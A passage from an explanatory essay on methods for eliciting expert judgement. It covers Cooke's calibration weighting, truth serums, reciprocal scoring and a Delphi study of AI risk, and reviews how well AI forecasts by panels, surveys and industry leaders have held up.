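Experts give three values for each question, and they should think that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 95% chance of falling below the third. These values create four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Writing *p*ₖ for these expected shares, *s*ₖ for the actual ones and *N* for the number of test questions, the test statistic is

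*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

The calibration score *C* is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large through bad luck:

*C* = P(χ² ≥ *T*)

Here χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of intervals. A high *C* is good. The table shows two experts who each answered ten test questions.

| | Below 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% value | *T* | *C* |
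|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| Expert B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

For A, the sum is 0.6 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 0.75, and multiplying by 20 gives 15.0. A was 90% sure of each range but missed six times out of ten. B missed twice, which could easily be bad luck.

Calibration alone would reward experts for giving enormous ranges. Someone whose ranges never miss, and whose middle values are too high as often as too low, would get a respectable 0.55 on ten questions. Cooke therefore also scores information, or how tightly an expert concentrates the probability:

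*I* = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ Σₖ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ᵢₖ)

For each question *i*, *r*ᵢₖ is the share of the whole range of answers that interval *k* covers. The range includes every expert's values and the true value, plus a 10% margin at each end. If the range runs from 0 to 100, and A typically says 40, 50 and 60 while B says 20, 50 and 80, A's information score is 1.15 and B's is 0.23.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score (*C*) times their information score (*I*). Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. A's product is about 0.002 and B's is 0.19, so B gets 99% of the weight even though A is five times as informative. Any cut-off between their calibration scores would remove A altogether.

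Suppose A has a Turing Award and B is an unknown postdoc. A gives an event a 60% chance and B gives it 10%. Weighting their estimates equally produces a forecast of 35%, while Cooke's weights produce about 11%. If B had the award instead, the forecast would still be about 11%, because the formula doesn't include reputation.

Ten questions are a very small test, however. If two of A's misses, one at each end, had landed just inside the range, the counts would have been 2, 3, 3 and 2. A's calibration score would have risen to 0.10, and A's share of the weight from 1% to 38%. Equal weights avoid this noise, an argument that *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) repeats from earlier critics.

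### How well the protocols have worked

Cooke's model is the easiest to check, because every study that uses it includes questions with known answers. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, collected 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015 on subjects such as volcanoes, invasive carp and air traffic control. Weighting experts by performance scored better than weighting them equally in 32 of them. But the comparison reused the questions and the scoring formula that had set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) argues that such a test may automatically favour Cooke's method.

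Cross-validation deals with the first of these problems. Ten test questions can be split in 45 ways into eight for setting the weights and two for testing them. When Colson and Cooke averaged over all such splits, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would happen about once in 1,000 tries. Performance weights fell short most clearly in a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, where they did worse however many questions were used to set them. With 16 newer studies included, they did better in 42 of 49.

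Performance weighting won these comparisons because it produced narrower ranges. On the questions held back for testing, its average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Someone worried mainly about overconfidence could reasonably choose equal weights based on the same data.

Cooke and colleagues also compared how close the forecasts came to the truth, a measure that doesn't depend on Cooke's own scores. They report that a plain average of the experts' medians had a typical error 65% larger than the median of the performance-weighted combination, so the weighted combination reduced the error by 39%. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights already reduced it by about 32%. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them properly, and little came from testing the experts.

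Cooke has co-written much of this research on his own method, and others have found weaker results. In an early check by Robert Clemen, performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could be chance, and a later analysis of 40 studies by Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found no significant difference. Both analyses removed one question at a time and predicted it from the rest. Cooke objects that removing a question shifts weight towards the experts who got it wrong, and the new weights are then tested on that same question. This is unfair to performance weights, but the critics were right to ask for a test on new questions.

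The results for individual experts are more worrying than the dispute about weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* that only 133 of 516 experts had calibration scores above 0.05. Organisers had carefully chosen these specialists for questions in their own fields, yet about three quarters of them did so badly that bad luck was an unlikely explanation.

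Some experts were reliably better than others. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which should change little if the best scorers had simply been lucky. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

The evidence for IDEA is encouraging but more limited. Its developers write in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* that groups using it have accurately predicted which research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. Burgman's team also reportedly did well in the geopolitical forecasting tournament that made superforecasters famous, but according to Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment*, the organisers hadn't released the data. Burgman's earlier workshops on expert status used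 much the same sequence, and group averages did well there too.

Many of the finer details of elicitation protocols have little evidence behind them. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the choices an organiser has to make and found a lack of empirical evidence for the advice on almost all of them.

Granger Morgan, an engineer and policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a more basic problem in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), which is that experts have knowledge that supports a prediction on some topics, but nobody does on others. Citing Morgan, Colson and Cooke warn that predictive expertise may not exist if the outcome depends heavily on how people behave. Their example of an ideal question is how toxic a new substance is to humans. Scientists could measure this in theory but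 not in practice, and they have related evidence from animals.

Some questions about AI, such as how much a given model would help a beginner write malicious software, resemble the toxicity question. When human-level AI will arrive is a different kind of question, because the answer depends on investors, governments and possibly wars. Morgan also opposes merging experts' distributions unless a decision requires it, because merging hides their disagreement. In the slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for the missing science.

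### Rewarding honesty when no answer will come

Cooke's weights give experts a reason to be careful on the test questions, but not on a question about 2100. A proper scoring rule can't help there either, since it needs a known outcome. Several researchers have therefore tried to reward people based on how their answers compare with other people's.

The economist Dražen Prelec proposed one such method, the Bayesian truth serum. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004), respondents give their own answer and also predict how common each answer will be. They earn

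ln(actual share giving the same answer / average predicted share)

plus a bonus for accurate predictions. The average here is a geometric mean. This rewards answers that are more common than people collectively expected, including minority ones.

In the 2022 survey of language researchers, for example, respondents expected 47% to agree that scaling would be enough, but only 17% did. Using these figures as an approximation, each person who agreed would score ln(0.17/0.47), or −1.0, and each who disagreed ln(0.83/0.53), or +0.45.

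This method encourages people to answer honestly. Someone who doubts scaling can take their own doubt as evidence that doubters exist, so they should expect doubt to be a little more common than other people predict. Reporting doubt therefore gives them the best expected score. The same reasoning applies to someone who believes in scaling.

This argument requires everyone to start from the same assumptions about how opinions are distributed, and to differ only in what they have learned since. It also requires many respondents, each of whom expects the others to be honest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that strategies in which people don't tell the truth can pay at least as well. Researchers could easily use the data to check whether respondents share their starting assumptions, but the review found no study that reported doing so. Hinton and LeCun almost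 certainly don't share theirs. Even a perfect truth serum rewards only sincerity, so it would still pay everyone in a field for a mistaken belief they sincerely held.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with strong records into separate groups and pay each person for predicting another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth.

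In one illustration, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable because anyone who changes theirs alone loses the prize. The lower-effort answers stop being stable if one forecaster always works hard, the others know this, and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same number. That last condition is very hard to meet for questions about AI.

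Karger and colleagues list four ways the method can fail, with a remedy for each:

- Forecasters may expect the other group to be biased and copy the bias. The remedy is to choose people with good records.
- They may ignore evidence that they think only they have. Large teams make this less likely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.
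- They may be lazy, so the organisers should require visible contributions and have judges rate the reasoning.
- Friends in different groups may collude, which the organisers can make harder by keeping the membership secret.

The first failure seems the most serious for AI. Suppose a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about matching the panel, with weight π, and that both penalties are squared errors. The best report is

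(α × own estimate + π × expected panel median) / (α + π)

In the pilot study on faster AI progress described earlier, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. A specialist who privately believes 20% and expects the panel to say 8% would report 14% if the truth and the prize mattered equally, and about 9% if the prize mattered nine times as much. The superforecasters' good track records don't solve this, because the specialist may think they are excellent on elections and wrong about AI.

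Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that resolved within a month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win money for accuracy, another could win money for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery unrelated to accuracy. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used people's full ranges, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group (−0.61 against −0.51).

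This is good evidence that predicting a trusted panel can motivate people as effectively as predicting reality does. It is much weaker evidence about questions that never resolve, because participants could look up the recent numbers and had good reason to expect the superforecasters to do the same. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams converged, but they were rewarded for matching each other, so their agreement is little evidence that they were right. Karger and other researchers have since argued in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) for using reciprocal scoring on existential risk, where feedback comes slowly if at all.

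### A Delphi study of AI risk

Researchers have recently applied structured protocols to AI. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists several studies from 2025 that used expert judgement to turn AI systems' results on hacking tests into estimates of risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader Delphi study, with 272 experts from 37 countries.

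Saeri and colleagues recruited people through direct invitations, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public form where anyone could nominate themselves. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

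The first round took place in September 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic" ones. They also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. In October and November they saw charts of the group's answers and other participants' reasons, without names, and could revise their own answers. The survey form already contained their previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. In total, 214 people (79%) finished all three rounds. Participants could put their names on the paper but not on their answers, so they could get credit for taking part but not for giving a striking number.

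Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic safeguards, both fell to 12%, and only five risks stayed above 10%. The experts mostly held governments and the developers of general-purpose AI responsible, and thought users and the public were the most vulnerable.

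These numbers sound much more alarming than those from surveys of the field, partly because "catastrophe" covers much more. It includes more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion in which nobody dies. The figures are also averages, which a worried minority can pull up, as happened with the extinction question in ESPAI. The risks shouldn't be added together either, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that 18 risks with a 10% chance each would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely, a calculation that assumes the risks are independent.

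Who took part matters even more. Delphi limits the influence of a panel's loudest member but can't correct for how the organisers chose the panel. These participants had made AI risk part of their work, some had nominated themselves, and they rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in. As few as 34 people rated some risks. Someone who has spent years on AI-assisted weapons probably finds them more worrying than the average AI researcher does. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which doesn't always make a risk look more serious. In their results, overreliance on AI came eighth when everyone could choose three top concerns from the whole list, although the people who considered themselves expert in it had ranked it 20th for severity.

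The study's claims of consensus apply only to vulnerability and responsibility. An item reached consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it. Of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most at the extremes. Some of this is arithmetic, because a median of five, the top of the scale, requires at least half the experts to have chosen five, which is already close to the 60% threshold. A median of three doesn't require that many experts to have chosen three.

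The team deliberately set no consensus rule for the probabilities of catastrophe, and participants continued to disagree sharply. The study is best read as a careful record of what specialists in AI risk think and how far apart they are. It doesn't measure what the field as a whole believes, and its forecasts have no track record yet.

### Time, test questions and missing knowledge

A participant who felt qualified to judge all 24 risks would have had to provide 48 probability distributions and 672 ratings. Few lab heads will spend their time that way, so a demanding protocol may lose the people with the most inside information. It may also lose people who care less about the subject, which reintroduces non-response bias. *Scalable Delphi* explores a less laborious option, in which language models play the panellists. However, copies of the same model are unlikely to make independent mistakes,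 so twenty of them may be little more informative than one.

Cooke's model needs fewer people but better questions. To test AI researchers, an analyst might ask them to predict next quarter's scores on ten benchmarks. If one new training method raised all ten scores, every expert who hadn't expected it would get all ten wrong because of a single surprise. Simulations in Calleo's *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) showed that related questions could cause the usual test to reject up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should reject 5%. In three real studies, Calleo's main estimates imply that 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, even 1,000 questions can't carry more information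 than about 15 independent ones.

A researcher who predicts benchmark scores well may be no better than anyone else at predicting unemployment in 2045. For long-range questions about AI, analysts can rarely find test questions that both resemble the real question and resolve soon.

Some experts may not have a single probability to give. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?* points out that standard methods assume probabilities can represent what experts know, though decision theorists have shown they can't always do so. Yoshua Bengio refused to give Martin Ford a date for human-level AI. He could fill in a Delphi form if he had to, but his number would suggest he knows more than he claims to.

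Even a perfectly run Delphi study of physicists on the day of Ernest Rutherford's speech would have missed the nuclear chain reaction. Anonymity would have removed the influence of Rutherford's fame, and Cooke's test questions would have given the most weight to whoever best understood the nuclear physics of the day, but Leo Szilard hadn't thought of the chain reaction yet.

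## Which forecasts about AI have been right

The dates of some forecasts about AI have now passed, so the accuracy of panels, surveys and famous people can be compared. Much of the best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock. It held a forecasting tournament in 2022 and has surveyed a large panel of experts about once a month since mid-2025.

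### A tournament just before ChatGPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made short-term and long-term forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants deliberated in four stages and earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

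By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
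| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But all four depended on the same improvement in language models. If they count as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1.

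Experts also expected more from green technology than superforecasters did, but there their optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual total was 0.01 million. People who work on a technology may generally expect more of it, as AI Impacts argued about AI researchers. If so, they will seem to have forecast well whenever progress is fast, even if they didn't understand why it would be.

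Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public, and the median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual's. But individual forecasters did no better than two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The questions favored these rules, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

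### Who is on the LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and should run for at least three years. It asks experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public five or six questions a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three surveys. In total, 339 experts completed at least one of them: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy.

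The team wanted prominent people whom policymakers might consult, so it compiled lists of highly cited authors, people who wrote top-rated conference papers, leading economists, technical staff at AI companies and researchers at think tanks. Of about 4,000 people on the expanded lists, 7% took part, ranging from 3.5% of those in industry to 11% of those in policy. The team also invited 173 people from TIME magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2023 and 2024, and 12 of them (7%) joined. These famous people were about as willing to take part as those on the expanded lists, even though some of the 173 couldn't join because they didn't fit any of the four groups.

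Because so few people accepted, the panel could easily have been skewed. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this. Correcting for lab employment alone would have required counting each lab employee about 2.5 times as much as anyone else.

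Reweighting hardly changed the results, which is reassuring, but it assumes that lab employees who joined the panel think like those who didn't. Several panellists also skip questions on which they have inside information, so the results are missing some of the best-informed answers.

Experts earn $2,000 a year if they complete every survey, and they can win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. For yes-or-no questions, the team uses the Brier score. For a quantity such as a test score, panellists usually give three values, which they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. If someone gives the value *q* for the chance τ, and the result is *y*, the penalty is

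τ × (*y* − *q*) if *y* is above *q*, or (1 − τ) × (*q* − *y*) if *y* is below *q*

Suppose a panellist sees a 25% chance that a score will be below 60. The penalty is 7.5 if the score turns out to be 90, but 22.5 if it is 30. Because overshooting is penalised three times as heavily as undershooting here, the panellist does best by setting *q* to the value they think the result is three times as likely to exceed as to fall below. This is therefore also a proper scoring rule. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top scorers could still tempt people to exaggerate, as in the contests described earlier.

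### What the panel expected

The table compares forecasts by LEAP's median expert with what happened.

| Question | Median expert | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
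| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helps to | 20% chance by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of problems that a mathematics PhD student might spend several days on. The best model solved 19% of these problems when panellists made their forecasts. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of at least 90% for 2030, and models passed that level more than four years early.

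The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, of which people had solved only one. LEAP's early results, as summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), put the chance of AI solving another by 2030 at 20%. Todd reports that AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. A 20% forecast for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The wider field had expected an even longer wait. According to Todd, ESPAI's median respondent in December 2024 thought AI wouldn't solve a major open problem of this kind until about 2054.

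The experts' miss on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, is not clear-cut. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress, but a reader replied that the set contained only 15 problems. Each problem is therefore worth almost seven percentage points. The earlier leading models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them, while the new model solved five.

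The forecast about software tasks was almost out of date before the survey closed. Panellists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. At the start, the published record was for tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

A median forecast should be too low about half the time, so one underestimate isn't evidence of poor judgement. But these forecasts all missed in the same direction, some by years.

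The panel has changed its views since it started. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the 2025 and 2026 answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who rated how important AI is likely to be by 2040. On a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In 2026, the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts on some questions, such as when AI would manage eight-hour software tasks, which they expected by 2028 and the experts by 2030.

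In the same survey, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050. This date applies only if most LEAP panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. A person who gave all the median answers would put the chance of AGI at only 40% by 2050 (half of 80%), 50% by about 2057 and 60% by 2065.

### A percentage that wasn't a probability

The LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23% for "rapid" progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans across intellectual and physical tasks, and 28% for "slow" progress, in which it is only a capable assistant. These figures became one of LEAP's most quoted results, but they were quoted as the chances experts gave each scenario, which the survey hadn't asked for.

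The difference matters, as the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. Her expected share is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

She should therefore answer 35%, because the survey scored this question by squared error. The same calculation in reverse shows that someone who had these expectations about the panel and answered 23% would believe rapid progress had only about a 5% chance.

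The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and the superforecaster David Mathers admitted to misreading it. The institute corrected its report to match the question's wording, and now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. But nobody knows how many people answered the question literally.

The institute had a good reason for asking the unusual question, because people in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress was, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that asking about colleagues' answers yields useful information even from a stubborn person who will say "rapid" whatever happens. titotal suggested also asking each expert for their own probability, which seems clearly better, since readers can't tell from a vote share alone whether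 an expert has doubts about AI or about the panel.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the mistake, also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers, along with other advances that Bouchard considered very unlikely by 2030. Experts may have given higher forecasts because the survey presented so much progress as the low end.

Karger replied that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings. That seems right for the finding that experts expect slower progress than company leaders do, since Murphy and colleagues say these leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029.

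### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts from several groups. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb was that anyone who expected leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

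Besides the mathematics and coding results, Todd's evidence includes the revenue of AI companies. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its very fast timeline, predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, though, events moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

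Todd's rule is generous to the leaders, because it allows a prediction to take up to three times as long as promised. A six-month prediction that comes true a year late does little harm, but the same ratio would let a five-year prediction take 15 years. Still, some of the more cautious forecasts missed by larger factors. LEAP's median expert expected AI to take until the end of 2030 to score 75% on FrontierMath, more than four times as long as it actually took. ESPAI's respondents expected AI to need about 29 years to solve a major mathematical problem, but it solved one in 21 months, about a seventeenth of the time.

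The two groups' records aren't directly comparable, however. LEAP's panellists answered questions that someone else had written before the results were known. Leaders chose what to predict and when, in interviews and posts, and whoever grades them has to decide which statements to include. Mathematics and programming are also where AI has improved fastest. Todd agrees that, as most forecasters expected, large effects on employment and economic growth haven't appeared. The disagreement about future employment is still unresolved. Some industry leaders have predicted overall unemployment of at least 10% to 20% by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger, whereas LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2%.

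The results in Todd's comparison are also closely related. A better way of training models to reason can raise scores in mathematics and programming, lengthen the tasks that AI can do, and bring in more customers. If every pair of six such results had a correlation of 0.7, the six would carry about as much information as 1.3 independent results. Eighteen months of rapid progress also makes anyone who always predicts rapid progress look accurate, just as a market crash does for someone who predicts one every year. To tell whether leaders have foresight, we would need to know how accurate their forecasts are when progress is slow.

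Todd isn't a neutral judge either. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype, so this result vindicates him. He is also a LEAP panellist, so he is assessing forecasts from a exercise he took part in. But he reports his own failures in detail, which a biased judge probably wouldn't do. He had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. For two of the five formal forecasts he reviewed, the outcome fell outside his stated range because he had expected much slower progress.

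### The leaders' misses

A different collection of predictions gives almost the opposite result. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 forecasts about 2025 from company leaders, researchers and online commentators. Nine were false or mostly false because they overestimated AI, one was wrong because it underestimated AI, and one was partly correct. The only fully correct forecast came from Gary Marcus, who said no single system would do more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of the year.

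In 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Taylor graded that prediction mostly false. In 2025, Musk said that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive in 2026 "for sure". As of early December 2026, that prediction had less than a month left to come true.

Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor graded this false "in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines as a measure. But Amodei didn't specify whether he meant all the world's code or the code at companies like his, or whether he was counting lines or useful work. A grader who counted lines at one AI company might have reached a different verdict, so when claims are this vague, much of a leader's score depends on the grader.

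Precise questions can also lead to strange verdicts. LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that on 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because the models had already been released.

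Taylor warns that people who publish striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Her collection and Todd's treat lateness differently. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor graded this false. AI solved such a problem less than nine months after the deadline, so Todd's rule would count the forecast as a near miss. McLau's forecast has a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better), compared with 0.86 for Todd's 7% forecast for the end of 2027 and 0.64 for the LEAP median of 20% for 2030. The scores don't rank the forecasters, because the questions were different. A failed prediction can still be more informative than a cautious one.

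Some bold forecasts were right. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said AI would probably produce world-class mathematicians within a year or two. According to Todd, Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Todd lists Schmidt among the few people who saw the progress in mathematics coming. Marcus was right about one set of tasks and badly wrong about another, so readers can't simply trust either the enthusiasts or the sceptics.

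### The enthusiasts who got the benchmarks right

One group forecast benchmark results well without being famous or carefully selected. The website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later helped review the answers. The 421 forecasters were far from a representative sample of AI researchers. They mostly came from AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and most had some professional or academic experience of AI, but usually no more than five years. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

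| Measure | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, with a human baseline of 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
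| Americans naming computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts mostly accurate and called the one for OSWorld fairly close. It later corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled that forecast's error, so the original judgement needs some revision. Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right, two were clearly too low, and the one for SWE-Bench Verified was too high.

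The group did worse on AI's effects in the world. It underestimated revenue by almost half and expected public concern to grow far more than it did. It also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in several areas. In the three areas with a clear result, the median probabilities were 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised the level in all three. The average Brier score for these three forecasts was about 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time.

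Forecasts of FrontierMath scores allow a rough comparison between AI Digest's survey and LEAP. The AI Digest group's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%. Todd's LEAP forecast, made in or after August 2025, was 32% for the end of 2026, and most of the panel was less bullish than he was. The AI Digest group, who were readers of a newsletter, had made more accurate forecasts months earlier than most of LEAP's distinguished experts. Differences in the information each group saw may explain part of the gap. LEAP told its panellists that the best score so far was 19%, while AI Digest updated its figure from 2% to 24% during its survey, after OpenAI announced its o3 model.

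In the AI Digest group, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate at forecasting AI than the rest, and if anything slightly less accurate.

### Two rounds of the same survey

The forecasts in the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers looked excellent for several years. Respondents predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay or winning at poker. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked their median dates in 2023 and found that six had been too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been sure that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not.

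A new group of researchers answered the same questions in 2022, and their forecasts were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than the group expected and none arrived later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. ChatGPT reached five milestones about three months after the survey, when the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done. The program Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers' median date for that milestone was 2027.

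Alexander argues that researchers judged how hard a task sounded and chose a waiting time to match. In both 2016 and 2022, they put tasks that sounded moderately hard five to ten years away, though by 2022 some of those tasks were months away or already done. If they had repeated their earlier waiting times, every predicted date would have moved six years later. The median date moved three years later, halfway between that and no change.

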